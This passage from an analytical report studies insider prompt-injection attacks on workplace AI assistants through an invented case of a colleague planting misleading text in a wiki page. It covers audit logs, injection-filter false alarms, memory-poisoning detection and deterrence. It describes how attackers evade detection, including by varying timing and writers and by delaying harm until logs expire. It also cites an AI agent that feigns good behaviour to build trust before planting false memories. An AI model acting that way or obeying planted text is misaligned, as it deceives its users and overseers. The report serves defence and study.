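Log retention periods start at each event, so an entry can expire before anyone discovers the harm. Google's *Data retention and lag times* lists six months for Drive, Gmail and Gemini logs. Administrators can't extend this period. They also can't delete entries, which protects the log from a dishonest administrator. But if Tom edited a page in January and it misled Priya's assistant in August, the log entry for his edit would be gone, though the page's version history might still show it. A long gap between the edit and the harm is especially likely when an assistant saves text in memory, where the author's name may already be missing.

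Prompts and answers have different retention rules. Google states that administrators can keep conversations in Gmail, Docs and other Workspace applications for anywhere from 90 days to indefinitely. By default, users can delete these conversations, so Priya could accidentally erase the evidence that she had asked an innocent question. The separate Gemini app keeps conversations for 18 months by default, but for no more than 72 hours if the company turns history off. Administrators have been able to place legal holds on Gemini app conversations since June 2026 (Google, 2026).

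Copilot's audit record shows that Priya sent a prompt and received an answer, but it doesn't include the text of either. Another Microsoft tool can display the text, but Microsoft notes that investigators need the right permissions and policies to see it. A company that discovers this after an incident may have to find out whether those policies were already on when Priya sent her prompt.

The records available also depend on the customer's subscription. A small firm on a cheaper Slack plan has no audit log, although it can save message edits. Google logs most Drive events only for files whose owners have a supported edition, so whether Tom's edit appears in the log can depend on which account owns the page.

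### From an account to a person

Even if every record has survived and the harmful sentence is in a version of the page saved from Tom's account, the investigator has to consider several innocent explanations.

Someone may have stolen Tom's session. After a login, a browser stores a token that keeps the user signed in, and an intruder who copies the token can act as Tom without knowing his password. The example login event in Slack's *Using the Audit Logs API* includes a session ID, a network address and a description of the browser. If the same session suddenly moved to another country or browser, Tom's denial would be easier to believe. Slack also automatically flags unusual actions and circumstances. But a network address may belong to a VPN that hundreds of people use, and an intruder working from Tom's laptop would leave the same traces as Tom.

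The assistant's records can contain less of this information than the account's records. Google's entries for Gemini can identify the user's device, but Copilot's audit details omit it, according to an undated Microsoft training page that may no longer be correct.

Several people may also use one account, such as a reception desk's login or a project account whose password the team shares. The log then identifies the account correctly but doesn't show which person used it. The investigator has to check shift rotas, door records or the devices themselves, which may show who was present without proving who typed the sentence.

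Tom may have pasted the text from elsewhere, such as a supplier's specifications, without noticing the instruction hidden in it. The page history would still show his account adding every word. When someone copies an entire file in Drive, Google logs both the original and the copy, so an investigator can trace the file back. Google's documentation describes no such event for a pasted paragraph. The investigator would have to search other documents and emails for the same wording, and could find the source only if it still exists.

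An assistant may also have written the text for Tom. If he asked Slackbot to update a page and Slackbot followed an instruction in somebody else's message, the edit would appear under Tom's account although he was another victim. The investigator could see this possibility from Slack's acting-agent field, then look up Tom's conversation with Slackbot and repeat the search from there. If the conversation does not show which messages Slackbot read, the search may wrongly end with Tom.

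When a page has several editors, the most recent one may only have corrected the spelling, so the investigator has to go back through the versions to find when the harmful sentence first appeared. The harm may also come from a combination of edits. One person might write a rule for a particular project, and another might later shorten the page and remove the words that limited the rule to that project. Each edit has a clear author, but neither edit alone would have produced the wrong instruction.

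### What can the company learn about an outside author?

The first three pieces of evidence are much the same whether the text came from a colleague or an outsider. Priya's company has its own records of what her assistant did and read. The last two pieces, the account and the person, differ greatly.

If the harmful text arrived by email, the investigator has the sender's address, but it may belong to a throwaway account or to someone whose mailbox the attacker broke into. If it came from an uploaded file, the company's log will usually show which employee uploaded it. In the Notion demonstration, that employee was the victim. If it came from the web, Copilot's audit record shows that Copilot used Bing search, but the company has no login record for whoever wrote the page. The company could ask the email provider or web host for more information, but might need a court order or the police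 to get it.

Outsiders who edit a company's files directly are only slightly easier to identify. Google's Drive log shows them as anonymous unless someone shared the file with them by name or through a specific group, and it does not record network addresses for events that outside users start. For users who are not signed in to a Google account, it logs edits and downloads but not views. An investigator might therefore know exactly when someone added the harmful sentence to a document but have no name, account or network address for that person. For Tom's edit, the same log would normally show at least his email address.

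Co-tenants fall between these cases. If Priya's company shares a Slack channel with another company, it can get the email addresses of the other company's members through Slack's export system, according to Slack. But it would need the other employer's help to check who was using an account or to question its owner. Each company sets the retention rules for its own members' messages, so if a co-tenant edits a harmful message, the co-tenant's employer decides whether Slack keeps the earlier version. Priya's company would have its own copy only if it had exported the channel before the edit.

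## How well can an attack by a colleague be told from ordinary work?

An investigation starts only after someone notices a problem, which is different from finding out who caused it. If the supplier phones to query an odd figure, Priya knows there is a problem but not that Tom's wiki page caused it. If a filter flags Tom's page when he saves it, the company knows immediately whose account wrote it, but still has to find out whether the page would do any harm.

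A company that checks stored text will first identify the account of whoever wrote it, while one that monitors what assistants do, for example with an alarm when an assistant sends out salary data, will first identify Priya's.

### Filters that look for instructions

Prompt injection filters, which score how much each item resembles an attack, suit material from outside. There is little reason for a supplier's PDF or an applicant's CV to contain instructions for Priya's assistant, so any such instruction is suspicious. But colleagues ask each other all day to do things like update a forecast or use a new template, and they write guides that are almost entirely instructions. Some of their instructions are legitimately meant for the assistant, such as a note on a project page telling it to leave draft figures out of summaries, and Tom's attack could take the same form.

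Filters can mistake harmless instructions or discussions of security for attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) found that 30% of a sample of false alarms were ordinary technical instructions and 26% were discussions of security or computer platforms. The defences in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved passages. Most of the flagged passages contained instruction-like language, such as documentation of system commands.

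A filter can do well on a standard test and still wrongly flag many harmless messages. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes a filter with an F1 score above 0.98, where 1 would mean no missed attacks and no false alarms. It wrongly flagged about a third of harmless security-related prompts taken from public collections. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to provoke errors, so the rate in an office would probably be lower, though an IT department's channel might come closer to it than a sales team's. Even with adjusted thresholds, none of the filters they trained could reach an F1 score of 0.95 while flagging 10% or less of these prompts.

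In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen filters on the text that tools return to an agent, such as calendar entries and transaction lists. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from a benchmark with no attack present, so every flag was a false alarm. The table shows five of the filters. A task counts as stopped if the filter flagged any result the task needed.

| Filter | Harmless results flagged | Harmless tasks stopped | Attacks caught with false alarms held to 1% |
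|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% |

Instructions were not the main cause of these false alarms. PIGuard, for example, flagged a message that only confirmed a password change. Formatting also contributed. ProtectAI v2 flagged 9.8% of software README files, but only 4.2% after Liu removed their markup. It flagged 1.2% of business emails, which suggests that everyday requests between people seldom trigger it. Even so, at that rate it would flag 6,000 of 500,000 messages.

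MURMUR does not report a false alarm rate for its ProtectAI filter, but the three ProtectAI filters Liu tested flagged between 3.5% and 30.1% of harmless results.

Filters also miss attacks in ordinary language. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) found that three filters rated the attacks they missed as almost certainly harmless, including instructions inside documents that changed what the assistant produced. Liu also gave a general-purpose model the user's request and asked whether each item was an attempt to make the assistant do something else. To avoid false alarms, Liu instructed the model not to flag ordinary requests between people. On another benchmark, one such model caught 61% to 69% of attacks involving code but only 1% of those that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. An attempt by Tom to distort Priya's summary would belong to the second group.

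### Five malicious items in half a million

Even a very accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Stefan Axelsson described this base-rate problem for intrusion detection in 2000.

A company's assistants read 500,000 messages, pages and files a week, of which five are malicious. The filter catches 90% of malicious items and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. The expected numbers of alarms are

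$$5 \times 0.9 = 4.5 \text{ true} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 499{,}995 \times 0.005 \approx 2{,}500 \text{ false}.$$

Only about one alarm in 557 is real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the company needs ten people working full time to find four or five bad items, and they are likely to become careless long before they reach a bad one. For half of the alarms to be real, the filter could wrongly flag at most about one in 111,000 harmless items.

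The assumed accuracy is already optimistic. Horizon-Labs, the best filter in Liu's test, flagged none of 339 harmless results, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-positive rate near 1%. On a second benchmark, it flagged 0.7% of 1,533 harmless results.

Suppose the company instead checks only items that led an assistant to access another person's private data. There are 2,000 of these a week, including four of the five malicious ones.

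| | Every item | Items that led to another person's private data |
|---|---|---|
| Items checked | 500,000 | 2,000 |
| Malicious items among them | 5 | 4 |
| True alarms | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| False alarms | About 2,500 | About 10 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.2% | 27% |

One person could now check all the alarms in a morning, but the company never looks at the fifth malicious item, which might be a page that makes a summary false without touching anything private.

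The narrower check also depends on records of what the assistant read and who wrote it, and these records are often incomplete. The company must also know whether each author could open the private data. It needs a strict definition of "led to" because Priya's assistant often reads Tom's page and her private messages while answering the same question, and counting every such overlap would flag far more than 2,000 items.

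The false alarm rate might rise as well, because the remaining harmless items look more like attacks than the average message. At 5%, the company would get about 100 false alarms for the same 3.6 true ones, still far fewer than 2,500.

*ADR* (2026) describes a system deployed inside a company to monitor AI agents. After two stages of automatic screening had removed most sessions, analysts judged 34% of the alerts they reviewed to be true and malicious, 17% true but harmless, and 49% false. These figures may not apply to someone like Tom, because the most common true alerts involved exposed passwords and keys, and most other kinds of attack were extremely rare.

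### What a known author adds

A filter that reads only the text treats Tom's page and a stranger's email alike. A company that also knows who wrote the page can compare it with what that person normally does.

The company can start with the author's history. If Tom has written 300 wiki pages and none of them addressed the assistant, the first one that does is worth checking. The company can also check for edits at unusual times or places, such as a 3 a.m. edit in a finance space he has never used. It can look for links between accounts, such as matching instructions posted within an hour by two people who never work together, or one device that signed in to both accounts. It can also compare the text with the author's role, since a rule about salary files is easier to explain from a payroll manager than from a warehouse supervisor.

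All of these signs have innocent explanations. People change jobs, work late, share devices and copy useful notes from each other. Tom can also avoid most of the signs by writing during office hours in a space he uses every day. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a slower attack, in which an AI agent behaves normally for a long time to build trust and then plants false memories. A person could do the same, and a long clean record would then make the attack look less suspicious.

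To tell an attack from ordinary work, the company needs accurate records of who wrote what. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), a defence for memory shared between agents, uses records of who wrote each entry and where it came from, but it assumes that nobody has forged them. Even without forgery, the records would be unreliable if the memory system dropped or confused names.

### Looking for coordinated memories

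Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, show how much a defence can learn from metadata without reading the text. MemShield checks the group of memories that an assistant retrieves for a question and looks for signs that someone planted several of them together. Each memory has a writer, a time and a context tag, such as the session it came from. For a group of $k$ memories, MemShield calculates

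$$\text{burst} = \frac{\text{pairs with close writing times}}{\binom{k}{2}}, \qquad \text{writer overlap} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different writers}}{k},$$

$$\text{context overlap} = \frac{\text{size of the largest group with the same tag}}{k}.$$

In an example given for MemShield, someone asks whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich, which contains meat. Three of the four retrieved memories support the answer "yes", and one writer added all three within four seconds in a single session. The fourth is an older, genuine definition. Three of the six possible pairs are close in time, so the burst score is 0.5. Two writers produced the four memories, so writer overlap is also 0.5, and context overlap is 0.75. MemShield combines these into a score of 0.91, which is above its threshold of 0.78, and flags the group.

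If the score falls below the threshold, a language model judges each memory separately, and MemShield flags the group if any of them looks malicious enough. Deshmukh and colleagues tested the system in 48 combinations of language model, search method and dataset. It caught 99% of attacks on average, compared with 38% for the language-model judge alone. The metadata check alone also caught 99%.

On average, the system flagged 9.6% of harmless retrievals. The abstract by Deshmukh and Das gives a limit of about 8.2% for the whole system, but the mathematical guarantee in the slides covers only the judge, and the metadata check adds its own false alarms. The false alarm rate exceeded 10% in 23 of the 48 combinations, though each of these had only 30 harmless groups.

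MemShield would probably miss a single careful insider. Deshmukh and colleagues exclude attacks that use only one planted memory, because there is nothing to compare it with. If Tom writes one misleading page, only the judge could catch it, and the judge did poorly on its own even against coordinated attacks. If he plants several entries, he can vary their timing and context by himself, but he would need other accounts to vary the writer. Detection fell to 87% when attackers varied the timing, 73% when they varied the writer, and 47% when they disguised all three signs.

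Ordinary office work could also look coordinated. If someone writes up a meeting as four memories in ten minutes and the assistant retrieves all four, the burst score is 1, writer overlap is 0.75 and context overlap is 1, all higher than in the sandwich attack. The tests used public collections of questions and code, where legitimate entries may be less likely to come from one person in one sitting.

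*MemSentry* (2026) points out that MemShield acts only after the false memories are in storage, and proposes checking each memory before the system saves it. This check doesn't need several entries to work, but it has to evaluate Tom's sentence in isolation.

### Watching how people behave

Long before they had AI assistants, companies looked for malicious insiders, often by modelling how each employee normally works and flagging departures from it. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) explains that this is hard in a large organisation because normal behaviour keeps changing, analysts have to retune the models by hand, and telling an attack from unusual but legitimate work requires knowing the person's role and current task. It concludes that existing systems produce far more false alarms than analysts can review.

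Better combinations of evidence can reduce the number of false alarms. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) cut them from about 80 a day to about six on a widely used dataset. Another method in the same comparison raised fewer than one false alarm every two days but found almost none of the insiders, so a low false alarm rate means little without the detection rate.

The dataset was CERT, which *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* calls a real enterprise dataset, but *OrgForge-IT* (2026) describes as synthetic, with simulated logins, emails, web visits, file access and device use. CERT is still the standard benchmark for this research, and *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) also uses it.

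Researchers have good reason to simulate logs, because companies rarely publish their employees' real ones and confirmed cases are few. But CERT is a poor fit for Tom's case. *OrgForge-IT* notes that CERT contains no Slack threads or wiki pages, and *Chimera* (2025) finds that its logs have realistic patterns of activity but little meaningful content. A real wiki log might show only that Tom edited a page on Tuesday afternoon, as he does most weeks, while the evidence of an attack is in the text he wrote.

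*Chimera* also discusses TWOS, a dataset of real people's activity. However, the participants were in a competition and were active at all hours, so a detector trained on TWOS could learn the wrong pattern for a normal working day.

A behaviour model might rate the victim's activity as more unusual than the attacker's. If Tom's page makes Priya's assistant open 40 salary files, her account departs from its usual pattern while his does not. The alarm would detect a real problem but flag Priya instead of Tom.

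### Planted decoys

A company can also plant files that nobody has a good reason to open and raise an alarm when someone does. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea from early "honeytokens" to documents that contact a server when someone opens them outside the company. The paper's own method hides an identifier in a document's text so that an AI service can recognise the document and block it. Because the service verifies the identifier cryptographically, the tests produced no false positives.

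Their method detects when people or malware send documents to AI services that should not have them. A workspace assistant has permission to read the company's documents, so the same mark would show only that it was working normally. Ordinary decoy files could also cause false alarms, since an assistant may open one while searching for an answer to an innocent question.

A company could adapt the idea by putting an invented price in a private file and watching for that number in messages or shared pages. If it appeared in a document that Tom can read, the company would know there had been a leak, but still not who caused it. A search for the number would miss a secret disguised as a meeting date, as in Bhatt and colleagues' example. Raz and colleagues did not test decoys against planted instructions of this kind.

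### Guidance for security teams

In March 2026, Microsoft published a playbook for detecting attempts to manipulate AI tools. It tells security teams to find out which AI tools employees use, monitor prompts, restrict access, investigate suspicious results, and keep reviewing their controls. In its worked example, a finance analyst clicks a link to a news site. An unapproved AI tool reads hidden text in the link along with the article and produces a biased summary.

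Much of the advice for this case depends on the attack coming from outside. The company can block the unapproved tool, strip the hidden part of the link and look for connections between outside addresses and odd results. Tom's page involves no unapproved tool or suspicious link. Watching for biased or incomplete summaries would still help, but only if someone knew what the summary should have contained.

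A second Microsoft playbook, from June 2026, covers investigations. Investigators first establish who used the AI system, when, and which services were involved, then look at the data it opened and any warning signs. In Tom's case, they would start with Priya. Examining what the assistant read could then lead them to Tom, if they check who wrote each file as well as how sensitive it was.

The security company DTEX studied a different act, in which an insider directs their own agent to take data. For *Detecting Claude Cowork Insider Threat Activity* (2026), its researchers sent commands from a phone to Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent on a work computer. In one simulation, the agent copied a summary of sales information into a draft email in 24 minutes. In another, it archived files and transferred them in ten minutes. DTEX, which sells monitoring software, recommends its own product and does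 not report how often its detection rules miss attacks or raise false alarms.

Two of its observations are still relevant to Tom's case. Where logs do not separate an agent's actions from its user's, records of which program started which can help. DTEX also found that the agent left a consistent pattern of activity on the computer, but says this pattern becomes less useful as a warning once a company approves the agent and many people use it. Similarly, CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat* quotes a DTEX director's point that downloads may not stand out if an employee routinely copies sensitive files to work on them.

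### The cost of suspecting the wrong person

In the narrower version of the invented example, nearly three out of four alarms are for harmless items. If the company treated every alarm as an accusation, it would wrongly accuse about ten people a week.

Some employees would come under suspicion more often than others. Text filters are more likely to flag people who discuss security or write technical guides. In *ADR*, the company's own security testers set off most of the alerts that were true but harmless. Checks on working hours could flag people who work nights, live in another time zone or work around childcare. Even an investigation that clears someone can damage their standing with a manager, and employees who fear being investigated may stop writing useful instructions for the assistant.

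The law also limits how closely employers may watch their staff, though the limits vary by country. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect no more personal data than their purpose needs. They must also assess the risks before using data in ways likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. A permanent profile of how every employee writes would be hard to reconcile with the first rule unless the employer could show why it needed one.

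*Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) concerned an engineer whose employer had monitored his messages and dismissed him for using a work account privately. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his right to private life and correspondence. It told national courts to ask whether the employer had warned staff beforehand, how far the monitoring went, whether the employer had a legitimate reason for it, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. They must also consider the consequences for the employee and whether safeguards were adequate.

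An employer could probably justify checking 2,000 items connected to private data more easily than reading all 500,000. It could also limit the harm of a false alarm by keeping a suspicious page out of the assistant's search results while someone reads it, without deciding whether Tom meant any harm.

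## Does being identifiable deter a colleague from attacking?

An employer would rather deter Tom from writing the harmful page than find it afterwards. Tom can be identified and could lose his job, so he ought to be more cautious than a stranger with a throwaway email address. How much more cautious depends largely on how likely he thinks the company is to catch him. When someone else's assistant carries out the attack, he may reasonably think the chance is small.

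Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening punishment. In *Deterrence*, a review of the criminological research, Nagin traces the theory to Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham and describes three properties of a punishment: its certainty (how likely it is to follow the offence), its severity and its speed.

### When an attack pays

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated offending as an ordinary choice. In his model, a person offends if the expected benefit is greater than what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. He writes the expected utility of an offence as

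$$EU = p\,U(Y - f) + (1 - p)\,U(Y).$$

Here $Y$ is what the offender gets out of it, including satisfaction as well as money, $f$ is the punishment converted into money, $p$ is the probability of conviction, and $U$ measures how much the person values a given amount. If Tom values every dollar equally and gains nothing by leaving Priya alone, an attack pays when

$$G > p \times L,$$

where $G$ is his gain and $L$ is what he loses if the company punishes him.

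Nagin points out that the certainty of punishment is itself a product of several probabilities, such as the chance of arrest and the chance of conviction after an arrest. In Tom's case, somebody has to notice the harm, trace it to his page, show that he and not someone else using his account wrote the text, and then decide to punish him. Suppose the chances of these steps, each given the one before, are 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7:

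$$0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 8.4\%.$$

If dismissal and its consequences would cost Tom $200,000, an 8.4% chance of punishment gives him an expected loss of only $16,800. A supplier who offered him $20,000 to reveal the highest price his company would pay could therefore make the attack worthwhile for him. If the company improved its records so that the chance of tracing the harm rose from 0.5 to 0.95, his overall chance of punishment would be about 16% and his expected loss would be $31,920, which is more than the bribe.

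For an outside author, the first two chances might be the same, because they depend on the victim company's own systems. The company would then have to identify someone it has never met, who may live in another country. If the last two chances were 0.02 and 0.5, the overall chance would be 0.15%, and the expected loss from a $200,000 penalty would be $300. On these invented figures, Tom's expected loss is 56 times the outsider's, though his own risk is still low.

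Better tracing could raise the expected penalty to at most $60,000, because even if the company punished the culprit in every attack it noticed, it would still miss seven attacks in ten. Repeated attacks would increase Tom's risk, however. If each attack carried an independent 8.4% chance of punishment, he would have a 58% chance of being punished at least once over ten attacks. The true figure might be lower, since failed attempts are harder to notice and the same weakness in the records could hide all ten.

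An employer that disciplines people on weak evidence gives everyone less reason not to attack, because people who do nothing wrong may be punished too. If Tom had a 1% chance of losing his job over an attack he had nothing to do with, attacking would raise his risk by only 7.4 percentage points, an added expected loss of $14,800.

### Why certainty matters more than severity

In the simple condition, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the loss. An 8.4% chance of losing $200,000 and a 16.8% chance of losing $100,000 both give an expected loss of $16,800. Becker shows that this holds only for someone indifferent to risk. A person who likes risk would rather face the small chance of a large loss, so doubling the probability deters that person more than doubling the loss. Doubling the loss is the stronger deterrent for a cautious person. Becker concludes that if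 certainty deters offenders more than severity, as judges commonly believed, offenders must tend to like risk.

Nagin suggests another reason that applies well to an office. Much of the harm an offender suffers comes from other people's reactions, such as friends' disapproval and lost standing, and these can begin with an arrest, whatever the sentence. Suppose that being exposed as the culprit would damage Tom's friendships and prospects by the equivalent of another $50,000, even if the company took no action. Multiplying the probabilities of the first three steps gives a 12% chance of exposure, so this adds $6,000 to his expected loss.

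Evidence from crime generally suggests that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US National Institute of Justice, calls certainty "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Nagin bases a similar conclusion partly on studies in which penalties changed sharply. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Offending in Florida barely changed at 18, when much harsher adult penalties begin. By contrast, in a randomised trial, the imminent threat of a short time in jail made people much more likely to pay overdue court fines.

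Becker explains that an authority might still rely on harsh penalties because catching more people requires staff and equipment, while raising the penalty for the few who are caught looks cheap. A company faces a similar temptation, since it can add a line about dismissal to its AI policy in an afternoon, while keeping a complete record of what every assistant reads takes money and work.

Nagin's findings on policing also give some reason for caution about audit trails. He attributes most of the deterrent effect of police to their visible presence, and he doubts that better investigations raise the risk of arrest much. An audit trail mainly helps with investigations, after the harm is done. Even visible police may not deter every kind of offence. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply, but fraud, which is closer to Tom's attack, was less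 affected.

Tom acts on his own estimate of the chance of being caught, which may be far from the real one. *Arrested Development* reports that several studies found no relationship between the actual risk of punishment and people's estimates of it, and criticises Nagin and a co-author for dismissing those results. If that pattern holds in offices, a company could improve its logs without deterring anyone. But a company could publicise the change more easily than a government could, because it can write to all its staff. Similarly, the gap in Copilot's audit records would have reduced deterrence only among people who knew about it.

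Researchers know less about how the speed of punishment affects deterrence. Nagin notes that speed is hard to measure and that even the theory is unclear, since a person may prefer to delay a fine but get other punishments over with.

### What the workplace studies measured

Information systems researchers borrowed deterrence theory from criminology in the 1980s (Siponen, Soliman and Vance, 2021, *Common Misunderstandings of Deterrence Theory in Information Systems Research*). In 1990, a study by Straub linked measures such as written policies and security software to less computer misuse. D'Arcy and Hovav (2004) report this result in *Effectiveness of IS Security Countermeasures* and add that research on how such measures affect individual employees had been inconclusive.

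*User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse* (D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta, 2009) tested the theory on 269 computer users at eight companies. Awareness of security policies, training and computer monitoring appeared to reduce people's intention to misuse systems. This supports the idea that a company has to tell staff about its controls for the controls to deter anyone. The severity of sanctions had more effect than their certainty, the opposite of the usual finding in criminology, and the effect of sanctions varied with people's moral standards. The study measured people's stated intentions, so it does not establish what they would do given a real opportunity.

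Trang and Brendel (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research*, combined 35 studies with a total of 10,547 observations. They examined the severity and certainty of both formal punishments and informal ones, such as losing colleagues' respect, as well as the speed of punishment. All five factors were associated with better compliance, with no meaningful difference between formal and informal punishments. The associations were stronger in cultures that accept unequal power or dislike uncertainty. The United States ranks low on both, so results from more hierarchical countries may overstate the effect on an American workforce.

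Trang and Brendel also found a stronger effect where the misconduct was malicious, which seems encouraging in Tom's case. However, only one of their studies examined conduct they counted as fully malicious, software piracy, and they grouped it with "partially malicious" conduct such as unauthorised access. They also used only correlations and excluded the effects of experimentally changing punishments. Conscientious employees may both follow the rules and assume that the company catches those who don't, which would produce a correlation even if the threat had no effect.

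Most of this research has the same weakness. *Online Appendix* is a table that classifies 53 studies of employee rule-breaking, published between 2000 and 2022, by the type of data they used. Forty-nine relied entirely on self-reports, one combined self-reports with observation, one was a meta-analysis, and only two used archival records of conduct.

Both archival studies were about cyberloafing, the use of the internet at work for private purposes. Glassman and colleagues (2015) found that a filter asking for confirmation reduced it more than filters that blocked sites or set quotas. Hensel and Kacprzak (2021) found that punishing offenders changed the behaviour of both the punished and the unpunished for at least the three months until the data ended. Their study had no control group, so something else may have caused the change.

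Jiang, Siponen and colleagues (2023) followed a workplace for longer in *The Impacts of Internet Monitoring on Employees' Cyberloafing and Organizational Citizenship Behavior*. Monitoring reduced cyberloafing at first, but not four months later. It also made employees less willing to do helpful things beyond their duties, and that effect persisted. If a company relies on employees to write good notes for a shared assistant, monitoring might therefore make them less willing to write those notes even after its benefit has faded.

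Studies also differ on which employees respond to the threat of punishment. Kuo and colleagues (2017) surveyed nurses about the privacy of medical records and found that the chance of being caught and punished mattered, but the severity of the punishment did not. Jaeger and colleagues (2021) found that employees who viewed security rules positively followed their own standards and paid little attention to punishment. Those who disliked the rules but obeyed them responded to the threat, mainly to its severity. Tom probably resembles this second group more than the first, so he might worry more about dismissal than the nurses' answers suggest.

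An identifiable colleague is probably somewhat easier to deter than an anonymous outsider. But time spent on private websites is a poor proxy for attacking a co-worker, and none of these results gives a reliable number for Tom.

### Who has the least to fear

Being identifiable does little to deter a colleague who would lose little from exposure or expects to avoid it. The table shows how much these two factors can matter by varying the invented figures.

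| Attacker | Noticed | Traced | Tied to the person | Punished | Overall chance | Loss | Weight of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom, as before | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 8.4% | $200,000 | $16,800 |
| Tom, about to start another job | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 3.6% | $50,000 | $1,800 |
| Co-tenant | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.5% | $200,000 | $3,000 |
| Thief using Tom's account | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.15% | $200,000 | $300 |
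| Tom, with a good excuse | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.4% | $200,000 | $4,800 |
| Tom, with a long delay before the harm | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.7% | $200,000 | $3,360 |
| Tom, with both | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5% | $200,000 | $960 |

The threat of dismissal does not deter someone who has already resigned. Their old employer could still sue them or warn their new employer, but it might decide that doing so isn't worth the trouble. Before leaving, they can also plant text that takes effect after their last day, when the old employer can no longer call them into a meeting to explain it.

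An angry colleague may have as much to lose as anyone else and still attack. Becker's $Y$ includes satisfaction, so if Tom badly wants to humiliate Priya over a lost promotion, his gain may exceed any likely punishment. He may also not weigh the two at all. Among the studies in *Online Appendix*, Lowry and colleagues (2015) found that neither the certainty, the severity nor the speed of punishment significantly influenced reactive computer abuse, the kind people commit in response to perceived mistreatment. Xu and colleagues (2020) linked anger to a greater likelihood of misusing computers, and fear to a lower one.

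Monitoring could even add to the grievance. Posey and colleagues (2011) found that it was associated with more internal computer abuse. They surveyed employees at only one point in time, so the association may also arise because companies with more abuse monitor their staff more closely.

A recruiter can pay an employee to take the risk. If a criminal group offers Tom $50,000, that is about three times the $16,800 that the risk counts for in his decision. The group might instead threaten him, which would make refusing risky too. *Going beyond deterrence* (2022) reports that in recent studies most employees were willing to share confidential or regulated information under certain circumstances. Sharing a file is a smaller step than attacking a co-worker, but the finding suggests that recruiters don't have to limit their search to unusually dishonest people.

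Guests and co-tenants have less to lose if the host company can only remove them from a shared space. Their employers could punish them more heavily, but would first have to accept another company's evidence against their own staff. Employers may have little interest in doing so, particularly if the attack helped them in a negotiation.

A clear record of which account did what can even help someone who steals an account, because the company may stop investigating once it identifies the account's owner. An organisation that wants identifiability to deter attackers therefore has to protect its accounts from theft.

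### Excuses and delays

Tom can also reduce the risk by choosing an attack that looks like an honest mistake. If he can pass off Priya's wrong totals as the result of a rule meant only for his own team, the company may trace the error to him and still not punish him, because a fair manager would hesitate to dismiss someone over what could be a misunderstanding. In the table, this cuts the final chance from 0.7 to 0.2 and the weight of the threat from $16,800 to $4,800.

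An excuse can also make breaking a rule easier to live with. Criminologists call the justifications people give themselves, before or after the act, neutralisation. When Siponen and Vance (2010) took neutralisation into account, neither formal nor informal sanctions had a significant effect on employees' intention to break security policies. An assistant offers an especially convenient justification, because Tom can tell himself that he only wrote a sentence and the software did the rest. These studies did not test whether people think this way about assistants.

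Delay can make the harm harder to trace. A false rule in shared memory may not mislead anyone until the logs have expired and colleagues have forgotten who suggested it. Any punishment also comes later, though we can tell little from the research about how much that matters. But Tom has to wait for his gain, and he can't be sure that Priya will ever ask a question that the rule affects.

Combining an excuse with a delay reduces the weight of the threat to $960, not far above the outsider's $300. This works best for small distortions that could pass as mistakes.

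### What an absence of known attacks would mean

The attacks on Slack AI, Microsoft's Copilot and Notion AI described earlier were researchers' demonstrations, and Slack reported no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. That could be because the risk of exposure kept colleagues from trying, or because nobody noticed, particularly if victims took a false summary for an ordinary AI mistake. A company that does catch an employee may also prefer to handle it privately, to protect its reputation or avoid a dispute over the dismissal.

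These explanations are hard to tell apart from the number of public cases. Suppose there are 20 such attacks a year across all companies. Companies notice 30% of them, trace half of those to a colleague, and make one in ten of the traced cases public. The expected number of public cases is then

$$20 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.3,$$

and, if the cases are independent, the chance of a year with none is $e^{-0.3} \approx 74\%$. If deterrence were strong enough to reduce the attacks from 20 to two, the chance of a year with none would be 97%. A year without a public case would be only about 1.3 times as likely in the second world as in the first, so it would be very weak evidence that deterrence works. An employer could learn more from its own records of near misses and minor incidents, if it keeps any.

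Patlan et al. expected deliberate attacks in open forums and accidental harm in trusted workplaces, but they mentioned this only briefly and did not study behaviour in real workplaces. Their expectation is consistent with deterrence, because colleagues know each other's names and forum members may not. It is equally consistent with the simpler explanation that most people don't want to harm their colleagues.

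They also noted that one attacker could create several identities to get into different groups of users, and recommended strong authentication and limits on how often each user can send messages. Employers that issue one account to each worker have already made it harder to create extra identities. An open forum may let a banned user return under a new name, which leaves almost nothing to deter them.

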